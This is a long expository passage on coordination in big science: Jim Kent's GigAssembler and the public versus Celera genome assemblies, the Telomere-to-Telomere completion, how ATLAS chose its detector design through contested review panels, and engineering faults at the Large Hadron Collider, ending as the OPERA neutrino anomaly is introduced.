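By the spring of 2000 the sequencing centres had produced about 400,000 contigs, many of them from unfinished clones, but the public project had no program that could put them in order. Its leaders had two groups working on the problem, in case one failed. In the interview *Life, the Universe, and Everything* (Gitschier, 2013), the computer scientist David Haussler recalled that neither was succeeding.

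### Four weeks in May and June

Eric Lander, who directed the genome centre at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, had called Haussler in 1999 and asked him to help find the genes in the sequence. Haussler's team at the University of California, Santa Cruz, had never worked on assembly or been asked to. But Haussler estimated that a gene-finding program needs at least 50,000 continuous bases, and the contigs averaged about 10,000. One of his researchers, Nick Littlestone, designed an assembly program that Haussler thought elegant, but it could not handle enough data.

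Jim Kent, a 41-year-old doctoral student who had earlier written animation software, was building tools to use on the genome once someone else had assembled it. He grew nervous about relying on someone else to do it and decided to assemble it himself. Smith and Weber Morales (2001) report in *Some Assembly Required* that he wrote most of the 10,000 lines of GigAssembler between 22 May and 22 June 2000, in four 80-hour weeks, stopping to ice his wrists. Haussler also remembered the work taking about four weeks. On 26 June the public project and Celera announced their drafts together at the White House. Celera had finished its assembly only two days earlier. Santa Cruz posted the public one on the internet on 7 July.

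Haussler thought a committee could have argued about the problem for years, and that programmers who divided it into modules would also have taken years. He thought it needed one person, "a genius with everything in his head". Brooks would probably have agreed, though Haussler was not a neutral judge of his own colleague. A team at Celera wrote a more ambitious assembler, and according to *Barnacle* the National Center for Biotechnology Information, an American government institute, had a second program for the public data. So other people could solve the problem, and teams could do it too. But the public project needed an answer by late June, and Celera had been working towards its own since 1998.

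Kent also had less to keep in his head than Haussler's remark suggests. The centres had already joined most of the reads into contigs and put them in a public database. He had to know how each kind of evidence could be wrong, but not how a particular centre had done its work.

### What GigAssembler did

The program first had to find contigs that overlapped. Smith and Weber Morales describe a common way to do this without comparing every base with every other. A computer indexes where each sequence of 12 bases occurs. There are about 17 million possible sequences of that length, so each should occur by chance about 180 times in three billion bases. A single match is therefore weak evidence of an overlap, but a cluster of matches close together probably marks a real one, and a slower program can then align the two stretches exactly. The Santa Cruz team used up to 100 ordinary PCs, which took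 three days for the alignments and about two hours for the assembly.

GigAssembler then merged overlapping contigs into larger ones, which Kent and Haussler called rafts. As its main precaution, shown in their diagram *Merging into a raft*, the program checked each new contig against every contig it would overlap in the raft, not only the one it had matched. If a new contig D matched contig C but disagreed with contig A in the same raft, the match might come from a repeated sequence, and D might belong somewhere else.

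The program then had to put the rafts in order and work out which way each one faced, since a laboratory can read a piece of DNA from either end. The map of the clones showed roughly which contigs were neighbours. Messenger RNA, the copy of a gene that a cell uses to make a protein, gave finer detail. If the first part of a messenger RNA matched one raft and the next part matched another, the two rafts had to lie in that order. Laboratories had also read both ends of many fragments of known length, and when these paired reads fell in different rafts, the program could tell which way the rafts faced and about how far apart they were.

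Haussler counted 13 types of input, and much of it was contradictory. *Assembling Puzzles from Preassembled Blocks* (2001), a commentary published with the GigAssembler paper, explains how the program dealt with this. The program scored how well each pair of blocks fitted together and joined the best-supported pairs before weaker ones. It used the Bellman-Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest routes through a network, to handle conflicts.

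For example, suppose one clue puts B at least 5,000 bases after A, a second puts C at least 2,000 after B, and a third puts C no more than 4,000 after A. The first two together put C at least 7,000 bases after A, so at least one clue must be wrong. The algorithm turns each clue into a link between two points and gives the link a length, negative for "at least" and positive for "no more than". A contradiction is a loop whose lengths add up to less than zero, here −5,000 − 2,000 + 4,000 = −3,000. The problem is easy to see with three contigs, but in a real assembly the loop might run through dozens.

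According to the commentary, joining the best matches first is a simple method but does not work well on short reads, because they seldom contain enough evidence to show which match is right. It worked on blocks of 10,000 bases, so Kent's program depended on the centres having assembled their clones mostly correctly. He and Haussler could not be sure there was enough evidence to order the blocks until they ran the program.

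### Seven drafts

Santa Cruz ran GigAssembler again as the centres released more sequence. *Working Drafts Produced by GigAssembler* lists seven versions:

| Data collected up to | Contigs put in (billion bases) | Contigs produced (billion bases) | Genome covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 May 2000 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 70% |
| 15 June 2000 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 82% |
| 17 July 2000 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 87% |
| 5 September 2000 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 87% |
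| 7 October 2000 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 88% |
| 12 December 2000 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 90% |
| 1 April 2001 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 92% |

The dates are when the team stopped adding data, not when it finished each assembly. The program produced much less sequence than it received because it merged the overlaps. Between July and December its output barely changed, but coverage rose from 87 to 90 percent. Some of the earlier output was duplicated sequence, and better input let the program detect more of the duplicates.

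These figures are lower than the ones the project announced. In June 2000 it claimed a draft of 90 percent of the genome, and Weitzman, in *The Human Genome Consortium paper*, gave 94 percent for the version published in February 2001. The figures probably differ because people counted different things. The sequenced clones spanned about 94 percent of the euchromatic genome, the less repetitive part that contains most of the genes. Draft clones have gaps inside them, so the merged sequence covered about 90 percent.

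### Celera's approach

Celera left out the clone map. It broke the whole genome into fragments of about 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 bases and read both ends of each, producing 27 million reads. In *Celera defends human sequence* (Holding, 2004), Robert Waterston, who led the sequencing centre at Washington University in St. Louis, said Celera had put a whole Sunday newspaper through the shredder, while the public project had first cut it into sections.

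Celera's reads covered the genome only about five times, but the fragments they came from covered it 39 times. If the reads left a gap, dozens of fragments would usually span it, and Celera could use their ends to tell which contigs lay on either side and how far apart they were. Celera could order its contigs this way without a map, but it still needed markers to assign them to chromosomes.

Celera's approach made assembly much harder. Kent started with at most 400,000 pieces, while Celera, by his account, had 50 million reads at one point. Finding the overlaps between them took about 10,000 hours of processor time on a computer that Smith and Weber Morales valued at $80 million. Celera had already assembled the fruit fly genome this way, but repeats make up only about 3 percent of the assembled fly sequence, compared with about half of the human genome.

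### Did Celera need the public data?

In *The sequence of the human genome*, published in February 2001, Celera tested its method on public data as well as its own. The public centres released their sequence every day, so Celera could download it, cut the contigs into simulated reads of 550 bases, and assemble these along with its own reads. In its *Comparison of draft human sequence versions from the public and private domain*, the Sanger Institute claimed that most of the data in Celera's assemblies had come from the public project. The simulated reads were about 36 percent of the data that went into Celera's program, but the public share would be about 60 percent if one counts the sequencing behind the contigs, because the public centres had read their sequence 7.5 times over, compared with Celera's 5.1.

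In March 2002 Waterston, Lander and Sulston, three leaders of the public project, took the argument further in *On the sequencing of the human genome*. They pointed out that Celera had spaced its simulated reads perfectly. Each overlapped the next by half its length, so there were no gaps and a program could easily join them up. With random reads at the same twofold coverage, about one read in seven would have no other read starting within its length. Waterston and colleagues tested this on the finished sequence of chromosome 22. When their program assembled the perfectly spaced reads, half the sequence lay in contigs of at least 421,000 bases. With random reads the figure was about 2,000 bases, and even at fivefold coverage it was only 11,000.

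Waterston and colleagues also objected that Celera had used the public project's maps to place its sequence on the chromosomes. One of Celera's two assemblies produced nearly 119,000 separate groups of contigs, too many to place with the available markers. For the other, Celera first sorted the reads into 3,845 regions defined with the help of the public clones, and it based all its biological findings on that assembly. Waterston and colleagues concluded that Celera had not produced an independent sequence, but they did not claim that its method could never work.

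Myers, Sutton and colleagues at Celera replied the following month in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*. They said they had cut up 677,708 separate contigs, not the assembled public genome, and had used their own paired reads to put everything in order. They also repeated the simulation. When they required overlaps to match exactly, chromosome 22 reassembled into 781 contigs. But draft sequence contains errors, so a real assembler must accept imperfect matches. Allowing a 6 percent difference raised the number to 2,433, and adding shredded data from the rest of the genome, with its many copies of the same repeats, raised it to 10,142. When they shredded all the public data and tried to reassemble it, they got about 2.1 million contigs, three times as many as they had started with.

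Both simulations are probably right about what they simulated. Waterston and colleagues used finished sequence, which was then about a fifth of the public data; most of the rest was draft. The public project's work could well have survived the shredding in some regions and not in others. Myers and colleagues admitted that neither of their assemblies was a "completely 'pure'" use of their method, and they did not answer the objection about the maps. Resolving the argument required an assembly made without the public contigs.

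Celera had made a whole-genome shotgun assembly of the human genome in December 2001, but did not publish it until 2004. In *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies*, Istrail, Sutton and colleagues compared it with the nearly complete public sequence of 2003. Celera's assembly contained 93 percent of that sequence, with about 97 percent of the matching parts in the right order. This is good evidence that Celera's method could produce a draft from its own reads, although the team also used the public marker maps and 104,000 pairs of public reads from the ends of clones. It doesn't show that Celera could have done so when it published in 2001, because the team had improved its software since then. Craig Venter, Celera's founder, hoped the result would end what he called "whining". Waterston told Holding that it would have been good to have this information three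 years earlier, and that the sequence still had lots of holes.

The comparison also helped with the question of how to divide the work. The drafts from around the time of the 2001 papers each covered 86 to 88 percent of the later reference but missed different parts, and together they covered 96.7 percent. Celera's drafts had more of their sequence in the right order. The public draft contained 108 million bases of long duplicated regions, two to four times as much as Celera's drafts, probably because the centres had assembled each clone separately. In The Scientist's *Refining the genome*, the geneticist Evan Eichler said Celera's method worked well for 95 percent of the euchromatic genome but failed "miserably" on long duplications that were more than 98 percent identical.

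### Reading the whole genome

Kent's assembly gave the public project a sequence that nobody had yet interpreted. He delivered it four days before the White House announcement, and Haussler remembered the entire international team furiously analysing it over the weekend. The consortium then spent months on the paper that appeared in *Nature* in February 2001. Lander had recruited specialists such as Haussler from outside the sequencing centres because the work needed skills that not all the centres had.

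A centre that had finished a clone could look for genes in it, but it couldn't count the genes in the genome or tell whether a stretch of DNA also occurred on another chromosome. The analysis group could do both, and it estimated that people have 30,000 to 40,000 protein-coding genes, only about twice as many as a worm or a fly. It also found that regions near the middles and ends of chromosomes were full of recent copies of sequence from elsewhere in the genome.

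Both results depended on imperfect assemblies and predictions. Celera reported strong evidence for 26,588 protein-coding transcripts and weaker evidence for about 12,000 more genes, but the complete sequence of 2022 has just under 20,000 predicted protein-coding genes. Myers and colleagues calculated that the public draft contained about 140 million bases of accidental duplication, which researchers could mistake for real copies. Assembling the genome let the group study all of it, but errors in the assembly could affect the results.

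Soon after finishing GigAssembler, Kent adapted a program he had written to display worm genes and made the Human Genome Browser, a website that shows any part of the sequence alongside what people have learned about it. By 2001 it had 20 to 25 layers of information, such as genes and gaps, from groups in England, France and the United States. Kent had made four or five of them. A biologist could use the browser to look up another group's results without contacting that group. The browser is an example of boundary infrastructure, the shared tools that every group in a project can consult.

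Kent told Smith and Weber Morales that "no one really has any authority over anyone else" in the project, and that it worked because everyone wanted the same thing. This fits his own experience, since nobody had given him the assembly job. But the project's leaders had some control. The funders had used their influence to make the centres release data, Lander chose whom to invite, and Francis Collins, who headed the American part of the project, had arranged with Venter to declare the race a tie.

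### The last eight percent

The sequence that the project declared complete in 2003 left out about 8 percent of the genome. Nurk, Koren and colleagues (2022) explain in *The complete sequence of a human genome* why later work on the reference made little progress with the remaining gaps. Much of the missing DNA consisted of long repeats, which scientists had trouble cloning in bacteria, and the centres could read only DNA that had been cloned.

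The clones also came from several people. When the clones on either side of a gap came from people whose DNA differed there, sometimes no sequence could fit both. The centres could not detect this problem by checking single clones either.

Nurk and colleagues, of the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium, used six technologies to examine the whole genome of one cell line and combined the results, instead of giving centres different regions to sequence. One machine produced reads of about 20,000 bases with an error rate of 0.1 percent. Another produced reads of more than 100,000 bases, but more than 5 percent of the bases were wrong. A single read could now be almost as long as a whole clone had been in the 1990s, and nobody had to grow the DNA in bacteria.

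They chose the CHM13 cell line because it came from an abnormal pregnancy in which the mother's chromosomes were lost and the father's had doubled. Its two copies of each chromosome were almost identical, so two reads that differed slightly almost certainly came from different places in the genome, not from different parental copies.

The assembly still needed human judgement. A program used the accurate reads to build a graph in which each point was a stretch of sequence and each link was an overlap between two stretches. Each chromosome should then be a path through the graph. Where repeats tangled the paths, the researchers used the number of reads at each point to estimate how many times that sequence occurred. If a point had twice the usual number, for example, the path probably had to pass through it twice. They resolved most tangles by hand this way and used the longest reads to resolve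 the rest.

The finished sequence has 3.055 billion bases and adds or corrects 238 million, nearly 8 percent of the total. Nurk and colleagues estimate about one error in every ten million bases, a thousandth of the rate allowed by the standard set at Bermuda. Other researchers had already sequenced 647 clones from the same cell line. Of these, 644 matched the finished sequence almost exactly, and the other three differed because of errors in the clones.

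Even this sequence has places where the reads were too short. The genes for ribosomal RNA, part of the cell's machinery for making proteins, occur in long rows of nearly identical copies on five chromosomes. For three of these rows, the researchers could estimate the number of copies of each version but couldn't work out their full order, so they grouped the copies by version in the published sequence.

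CHM13 had no Y chromosome either. The consortium later added one from HG002, a cell line from a man. *A complete diploid human genome benchmark for personalized genomics* describes how researchers then completed the rest of his genome, starting with an assembly that used his parents' reads as well as his own.

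## How ATLAS was designed without a single integrator

The genome centres could work separately because one centre's stretch of DNA did not alter another's. The groups that built ATLAS did not have this advantage, because the parts of a particle detector share limited space and particles lose energy in one part before they reach the next. In 1992 nobody had even settled what the parts would be. Tuertscher and colleagues concluded that nobody at ATLAS understood enough of the whole machine to dictate its design, although a project like this seems to need someone who does.

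### Fifty groups and two designs

ATLAS grew out of two CERN experiments of the early 1980s, UA1 and UA2. According to Hoffmann's 1996 *Evolution of Collaborative Engineering in Particle Physics Experiments*, CERN's own staff supplied close to half of the UA1 detector. Only three outside partners built other major parts, so the interfaces were simple and people could settle important questions around a table.

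In 1990 CERN began a programme to fund 50 groups of scientists developing new detector technologies. By 1992 four collaborations had formed, each proposing a complete detector. CERN had limited money and urged them to join forces. Two of them, EAGLE and ASCOT, merged that July to form ATLAS. The new collaboration's first official document, in October, still listed several alternatives for each subsystem.

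No one person could simply choose between the competing designs. The institutes had signed only a memorandum that no one could enforce, and a group whose design lost could leave, taking its staff and national funding with it. The choices also required too much knowledge. The collider would produce more radiation and more collisions than any earlier detector had faced, so the physicists could not reuse old designs, and some of the technologies they were choosing between did not exist yet. Before the merger, someone had proposed a "parity commission" to protect the interests of both sides, but participants saw it as a move to centralise decisions and dropped it. Instead, every institute had one vote on a collaboration board, whatever its size, and decisions needed a two-thirds majority.

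Tuertscher and colleagues reconstructed what happened next mainly from CERN's archives. They had summaries or minutes of 65 plenary meetings, 68 collaboration board meetings and 155 meetings of the executive board, which followed schedules and money. They also had records of 40 review panel meetings, the personal notes of a senior scientist who attended all 40, and 128,015 emails. They did 108 interviews and made 12 field visits of about a week each. Because the interviews took place between 2005 and 2010, more than ten years after the main choices, the researchers used them to explain and check the documents. The emails are especially valuable because people wrote them before they knew whose design would win.

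### A contest over the calorimeter

People first needed a way to follow each other's work. Anyone at ATLAS could read the minutes, design reports and mailing lists, and the groups shared simulation software and conventions for presenting results. These documents and tools, together with the members' common training, were the boundary infrastructure of ATLAS. With it, a physicist could examine another group's claims without asking its permission.

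The groups then had to choose between rival designs for each component. One of the hardest choices was between two designs for the hadronic calorimeter, which measures the energy of protons and similar particles. Both used metal plates, in which an incoming particle would set off a shower of other particles. In one design, the shower would knock electrons loose in liquid argon, and in the other it would make plastic tiles give off light.

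A review panel took up the question in February 1993. Such panels included supporters of each proposal, neutral members from other subsystems and sometimes scientists from outside ATLAS. Each side had to circulate its documents in advance and present its results. The other side then sent what one participant called "nasty questions in writing", and the answers were due at the next meeting. The panel had planned to compare the designs by simulation, but its members realised that the two groups had built different assumptions into their programs, so they decided to wait for tests on prototypes.

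In September 1993 the panel recommended a hybrid, with liquid argon in the inner sections of the calorimeter and plastic tiles in the outer ones. Physicists considered this revolutionary. The panel put off deciding on the forward calorimeter, which catches particles that leave close to the beam. After another year of study, the panel recommended building it into the end of the detector, which also helped other subsystems.

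The participants learned from the argument, since a physicist had to understand a rival's design to ask a damaging question about it. People from other subsystems joined in because the outcome would affect them. One link they found was between the calorimeter and the inner detector, which tracks particles closest to the collision. The technology chosen for the inner detector put more material in the particles' path than the calorimeter group had expected, so some particles would start their showers too early and the calorimeter would measure their energy wrongly. Several calorimeter scientists proposed detecting these early showers before they reached the calorimeter, so that physicists could correct for them.

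Groups had a selfish reason to look for such links, because one way to win was to show that their design worked better with the components likely to surround it. Competition therefore exposed some latent interdependencies that an exchange of progress reports might have missed.

Tuertscher and colleagues call the result interlaced knowledge. For example, one person in the calorimeter group and one in the muon group might both understand a type of sensor, while another calorimeter physicist knows something about cooling the inner detector. Nobody planned who should learn what. People learned by following the arguments that affected them, and sometimes out of curiosity.

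By late 1994 the groups agreed enough to write preliminary specifications for the interfaces between the main subsystems, and they began to work in parallel. The specifications included "envelopes", the limits within which each subsystem had to stay. Everyone expected to revise them. In autumn 1998, engineers were still preparing a review to freeze the inner detector's envelopes before one of its parts went into production (Tappern, 1998, *Inner Detector Engineering Review*).

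### The magnet that shrank

The groups soon had to revise this division because of the magnet. The toroid that gives ATLAS part of its name is a ring of superconducting coils around the calorimeters. It bends the paths of muons, heavy relatives of the electron that pass through the rest of the detector. The original design had 12 coils and an opening 10 metres across, and everything else had to fit around those dimensions. In 1995 the collaboration realised that the magnet would be far more expensive and risky than expected. A working group of magnet experts and people from other subsystems recommended eight coils and an opening of 9.4 metres.

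Reducing the diameter by 6 percent reduces the area of the opening by almost 12 percent, which is close to the tenth of their space that the subsystems inside the magnet lost. No room was left for the inner detector's electronics. In September the collaboration set up a Global Descoping Task Force with members from all three main subsystems, and told them to consider the whole detector instead of representing their own groups. The task force sent details of its meetings to everyone in ATLAS and asked for comments.

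The task force decided to leave gaps between the calorimeters and the muon spectrometer for the extra cables and cooling pipes, and the muon group redesigned its subsystem to give up some space. But the cables now passed close to power supplies, whose magnetic fields caused noise in the signals. The task force added shielding, which put more material in the way of the particles and threatened to disturb the calorimeter's measurements, so the groups had to keep its effects to a minimum. Checking only whether the parts fitted together would have missed both the noise and the effects of the shielding.

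All this took 21 months. People began to worry about the magnet's cost in June 1995, and the task force reported in November. The collaboration approved changes to the calorimeter and inner detector in September 1996 and a new muon layout in March 1997. Oppenheimer needed only weeks to regroup Los Alamos around implosion, but much of the time on ATLAS must have gone into engineering work that would have taken months under any director.

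In 1997, interlaced knowledge helped the collaboration avoid a problem before anyone had built the cooling system for the inner detector. The detector's engineers wanted to use binary ice, a liquid full of ice crystals, because it removes heat very well. Scientists from other subsystems saw that it could harm the performance of their own equipment. Their concern alerted a task force to the risks, including water leaks, and the task force proposed an evaporative system instead, which also used less material.

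### The panel that did not argue

The muon review panel worked differently from the others, which gave Tuertscher and colleagues a comparison. It began in July 1993, mostly listened to presentations, and asked few searching questions. If someone raised a question again, the panel referred them to the minutes of an earlier meeting. The most serious scrutiny came from people outside the panel. One of them wrote to question a decision that the precision detector didn't need to measure one of a muon's coordinates. The panel's reasoning seemed to be that a separate trigger detector, which decides quickly which collisions to keep, would measure it anyway. The writer accepted two steps of the argument but not the conclusion, and thought it had drawbacks that the panel had not considered.

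In December 1993 the panel recommended one of the competing designs with little explanation, and the losing groups revolted. The recommended technology was slightly better on paper, but the panel had ignored problems with producing and installing it. Scientists working on the rival designs knew about these problems and had tried to solve them. The collaboration board rejected the recommendation, the only time it ever overruled a review panel. In February 1994 an independent chair brought the groups together, and by April they had agreed on a new design that used features of all three technologies.

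Tuertscher and colleagues then tried to measure the difference between the muon and calorimeter communities in 2,419 technical notes. They scored each note by how closely it matched words that signal a reason, such as "because", "since" and "therefore". They used latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that learns which words tend to appear in similar documents, so it can also recognise a note that gives reasons in different words. The calorimeter community scored high from the start. The muon community began low, rose after the revolt and peaked between 1996 and 1998.

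They also mapped who knew what. They identified 456 areas of expertise from the titles, keywords and abstracts, and linked two areas whenever the same person had written about both. The density of a community's knowledge is the share of the 103,740 possible pairs of areas that its members link. The calorimeter community had the denser network around 1994, but the difference between the two communities was smaller by about 1998.

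The third comparison covered delays caused by unexpected technical problems, which affected 9 percent of the calorimeter community's design tasks and 14 percent of the muon community's. The average delay was 2.7 months for the calorimeter and 6.7 months for the muon spectrometer. If these averages cover only the delayed tasks, the muon community lost nearly four times as much time per task across all its design tasks.

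The theory predicts this pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence that arguing prevented delays. Tuertscher and colleagues also analysed the inner detector community but plotted only the other two. ATLAS members saw one of those as a model and the other as a failure. Tuertscher and colleagues say that the comparison cannot establish a cause, and they rely on their reading of the documents to do so.

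Another explanation is that the task force had made the muon group give up space. A group that has to redesign its subsystem will probably have more delays and write more notes explaining its reasons. The database of delays began only in 1997, by which time the muon community was giving plenty of reasons. If poor discussion in 1993 caused the delays, it did so through design choices that the group had not yet corrected. The measure of expertise also credits every co-author of a note with all its topics, so a community that puts many names on each note could look more interlaced than it is.

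The revolt is better evidence. Rival scientists knew about production problems that the panel ignored, and the collaboration dealt with those problems once it had to listen. The numbers don't make clear how often such cases occurred.

### Were there integrators under another name?

Tuertscher and colleagues found that the knowledge of how the parts fit was spread among many specialists, but Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001) argued that a company at the centre needs to hold it. That company can buy components from others, but it must know more than it needs for the things it makes itself. One reason is that technologies improve at different speeds. If a supplier's electronics become much faster, somebody has to notice that the pump they control can't keep up. The other reason is that nobody can predict all the ways in which parts will affect each other. Brusoni and his colleagues based this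 theory on developments in aircraft engine control systems, according to the abstract quoted in *Managing knowledge in loosely coupled networks*.

Both sides agree that a project can't divide its knowledge as neatly as its work, and that somebody has to know things their own job doesn't require. They disagree about whether one organisation has to hold this extra knowledge.

ATLAS did have a central management, which Hoffmann described in 1996. It consisted of the spokesperson, a deputy, a technical coordinator and a resource coordinator. The people responsible for a subsystem made the decisions that affected only that subsystem. They referred decisions that affected several subsystems to the technical or resource coordinator, and more important matters went to the executive board or beyond. Hoffmann wrote that control over changes must follow "the hierarchy of the organizational chart".

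*Integration and installation* (2008), part of the collaboration's own account of the detector, describes the work of the technical coordination team, which was responsible for integration. ATLAS reviewed designs, then held further reviews before a group could start production. Engineers gave each subsystem three nested envelopes. The first covered the object and its manufacturing errors, the second added space for inaccurate positioning and sagging, and the third added the space needed to move it. They used computer models to check that no two envelopes overlapped. When parts had conflicting needs, somebody had to set priorities. For example, the magnet around the inner detector and part of the calorimeter were already fixed together, slightly out of line with each other, when they went into the cavern, and the installers gave priority to the magnet. Nearly everything ended up within a few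 millimetres of its target, although the central and end sections of the inner detector had to be 5 millimetres further apart than planned.

This team was close to being an integrator, but it worked mostly on space, schedules and documents. A computer model can show that two objects overlap, but not that ice is a bad coolant. The coordinators could see that a change would affect several groups, but they often needed the specialists to explain how. They also could not give orders to an institute. When one institute wanted to depart from the agreed design in 1998 to save money, the collaboration responded by arguing strongly against it.

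The review panels were even less like integrators. Each dealt with one subsystem and could only make recommendations, as the muon panel discovered. The Descoping Task Force, by contrast, spent about two months considering the whole detector and decided which groups should give up space. Its report had ten authors, including an H. Hoffmann, presumably the same man. Brooks would probably have recognised the task force's work as an architect's, even though it relied on comments from hundreds of specialists and the collaboration still had to approve the changes.

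CERN also looks a little like the central company in the theory of Brusoni and colleagues. *Organizational complexity in big science* (Merz and Sorgner, 2022) quotes a senior ATLAS member saying that the technical and resource coordinators both have to be CERN staff. Hoffmann wrote that CERN was concentrating on coordination, integration and a few key technologies. But it employed only about 100 research scientists at the time, compared with many thousands of visiting users, so it couldn't have been an expert on every part of ATLAS.

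Merz and Sorgner interviewed 30 ATLAS members, who typically called the collaboration "bureaucratic" and described elections with search committees and many steps of approval. Merz and Sorgner think these rules help keep the collaboration democratic, because informal decisions would favour well-connected people. Their interviews are about a later and larger ATLAS, so they are weaker evidence of how people chose the calorimeter in 1993.

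The claim that no single integrator designed ATLAS is well supported, but ATLAS did have a hierarchy, at least from 1994, when it adopted the organisation that Hoffmann described. It had several integrators with limited powers, and each of them needed the specialists' knowledge of one another's work.

### What it cost, and how far one case can go

A senior scientist told Tuertscher and colleagues that the review process was "scientifically very valuable but also very costly". Several panels took one to two years to make a recommendation. Plenary meetings usually lasted five days, so the 65 in the archive add up to about 325 days. The mailing lists averaged 27 messages a day for 13 years. Rival groups developed designs in parallel, and much of this work never went into the detector. One muon scientist wrote of "many man-years of hard and dedicated work" and thought the losers deserved at least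 a line explaining what was wrong with their designs.

Physicists also had to spend time learning about equipment they would never build. This takes less time than teaching everyone everything, since each person needs to understand only a few neighbouring subjects. But some of that learning must have been wasted, because nobody could know in advance which overlaps would be useful. Tuertscher and colleagues did not count the hours spent on it.

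The schedule also doesn't show whether the method was efficient. In 1999, according to ATLAS's *Physics TDR 1*, the collaboration had a strict schedule for first collisions in the summer of 2005, but CERN did not complete the collider until 2008, which gave ATLAS extra time. By 2001 the collaboration also lacked about 20 percent of the money it needed and planned to start with an incomplete detector. A project with a powerful chief engineer might have spent less, but it might also have lost the institutes that disagreed with the engineer.

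The choice of case is a problem because the researchers assumed that ATLAS had no traditional hierarchy, when they could have tested this against Hoffmann's account. In *The Emergence of Architecture* (2007), an early version of the study, Tuertscher, Garud and Nordberg explain that they picked ATLAS partly because the lack of such a hierarchy let them rule out central planning as an explanation. They supported the assumption with a sociologist's description of physics experiments, published in 1995. Nordberg worked at CERN, and the team later checked its findings with ATLAS participants, who might have liked a story about scientists reaching agreement through reason. But the researchers also reported the muon revolt in detail, which no one would have invented to flatter ATLAS.

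The physicists also had unusual reasons to cooperate. Hoffmann pointed out that the producer and the customer were the same people. Physicists who hid a weakness in their own detector would have to deal with it when they analysed the data, whereas an outside supplier might get away with it. They also shared years of training and could all read the documents, which Groves would not have allowed.

The CMS collaboration met the same physics requirements with a very different detector, which suggests that more than one design could have worked for ATLAS. The ATLAS panels needed a workable design that all the institutes were willing to build, and open argument may be especially good at producing that. It might be less useful for a problem with one right answer that only a few people can find.

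If Brooks meant that every large system needs one architect to design it from the top down, ATLAS is a counterexample. But we would need to compare ATLAS with similar projects to show that interlaced knowledge caused its success, or that such knowledge could replace the technical coordinators and task forces that ATLAS also used.

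## Faults between groups, and results no member can check alone

At ATLAS, scientists from other groups spotted the problem with binary ice before anyone had built the cooling system. Equally expert people missed three later faults at particle-physics laboratories. Two damaged the Large Hadron Collider, and the third led physicists in Italy to report that neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything, seemed to travel faster than light.

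### A force that four reviews missed

Fermilab, the American particle-physics laboratory near Chicago, built magnets that focus the proton beams just before they collide. The magnets stand in rows of three, one row on each side of a collision point. In each magnet, supports made of glass cloth and epoxy hold a heavy core inside a metal jacket. On 27 March 2007, engineers pressurised one row in CERN's tunnel to simulate the pressure from helium expanding when the magnets suddenly warm up. The supports in one magnet broke, the core shifted and a pipe tore open, but nobody was hurt.

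The pressure had pushed harder on one end of the core than on the other. Physics Today's *Multiple problems push LHC start to next spring* (2007) gives the difference as about 15 tons. The specified test pressure of 25 atmospheres produces about that much force on an unbalanced area 27 centimetres across. The designers knew the pressure, so they could have predicted the load. Fermilab (2007) reported that its engineers and CERN's calculated separately, the day after the accident, that the supports were too weak. But the designers had left out the lengthwise force, and nobody raised it in four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002.

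Any of the designers or reviewers could have seen the fault. Pier Oddone, Fermilab's director, wrote in its newsletter, Fermilab Today (2007), that they had missed something "extraordinarily simple". The reviewers presumably checked the forces that the designers had listed, so a fifth review of the same kind might well have missed the fault too.

The missing check was a test of the magnets as installed. Fermilab tested every magnet thoroughly, but only by itself, and the uneven load depended on what was connected to each end. Workers first put a whole row together in April 2005, in a surface building at CERN. A pressure test there would probably have exposed the weakness two years earlier. In November 2006, a heat exchanger inside a Fermilab magnet collapsed under pressure, but that accident did not lead anyone to the weak supports either. According to *Monday Accident & Lessons Learned*,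 a page by TapRooT, which sells methods for investigating accidents, the formal inquiry covered both failures and examined the agreements and specifications as well as the design.

Engineers fitted four metal cartridges to each of 18 magnets to hold the cores in place, mostly without taking the magnets out of the tunnel. Fermilab's *Updates on LHC inner triplet failure* (2007) reports that they finished in September. By then CERN had delayed the collider's start by eight months, to May 2008. Many people blamed the magnets for the delay, but Physics Today also lists a leaking vacuum pipe, compressor trouble and bankrupt suppliers.

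### The joint that nobody measured

The collider's main magnets carry current without resistance because liquid helium keeps them about two degrees above absolute zero. The current passes from one magnet to the next through joints that workers made in the tunnel, so testing the magnets beforehand could not show whether the joints were good. On 19 September 2008, nine days after protons first circled the ring, one joint failed while engineers were raising the current.

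CERN (2008) reported that an electric arc burned through the helium vessel within a second, letting helium escape into the vacuum that insulates the magnets. Relief valves opened but could not release the helium fast enough, and the pressure tore some of the magnets from their anchors in the concrete floor.

Bailey, Bellesia and colleagues put the resistance of the faulty joint at about 200 billionths of an ohm. At 9,000 amps, the current when it failed, that gives

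voltage = current × resistance = 9,000 × 0.0000002 = 0.0018 volts

and about 16 watts of heat. CERN's account has the power supply cutting out at one volt, more than 500 times as much, and the arc followed within a second. The protection worked as its designers intended, but it could not warn anyone about a slightly bad joint.

The people who ran the cooling system had the best chance of seeing the fault. Investigators later checked the temperature records from a test at 7,000 amps a few days before the accident and found about ten watts of unexplained heat, which is what this joint would have produced. Bailey and colleagues describe ways of finding bad joints from their heat and voltage, one of which uses the collider's existing protection system. Much of the equipment needed to check individual joints was therefore already there, but nobody was using it for that.

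CERN at first expected to repair at most 29 magnets. According to Discover's *Until Next Fall, LHC Smashes Only Hopes, Not Particles*, engineers eventually had to remove 53 for cleaning, repair or replacement. CERN Courier's *The subtle side of superconductivity* reports that fragments of insulation had also spread along the whole three-kilometre arc of beam pipe. The collider restarted in November 2009, 14 months after the accident.

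In its first report, CERN noted that nothing similar had happened when engineers tested the other sectors and their thousands of joints. Later measurements found two more bad joints in other sectors, so a sector could pass its power test and still contain the same kind of fault. CERN also ordered better pressure relief and stronger anchors, which would limit the damage from a helium leak whatever its cause. Like the spare tubes at Hanford, these changes offered some protection against problems nobody had predicted.

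### Neutrinos that seemed to arrive early

OPERA, an experiment in the underground Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, detected neutrinos sent from CERN, 730 kilometres away. In September 2011 the collaboration reported that the neutrinos arrived about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have. Light takes about 2.4 thousandths of a second to make the trip, so the neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light by about one part in 40,000.

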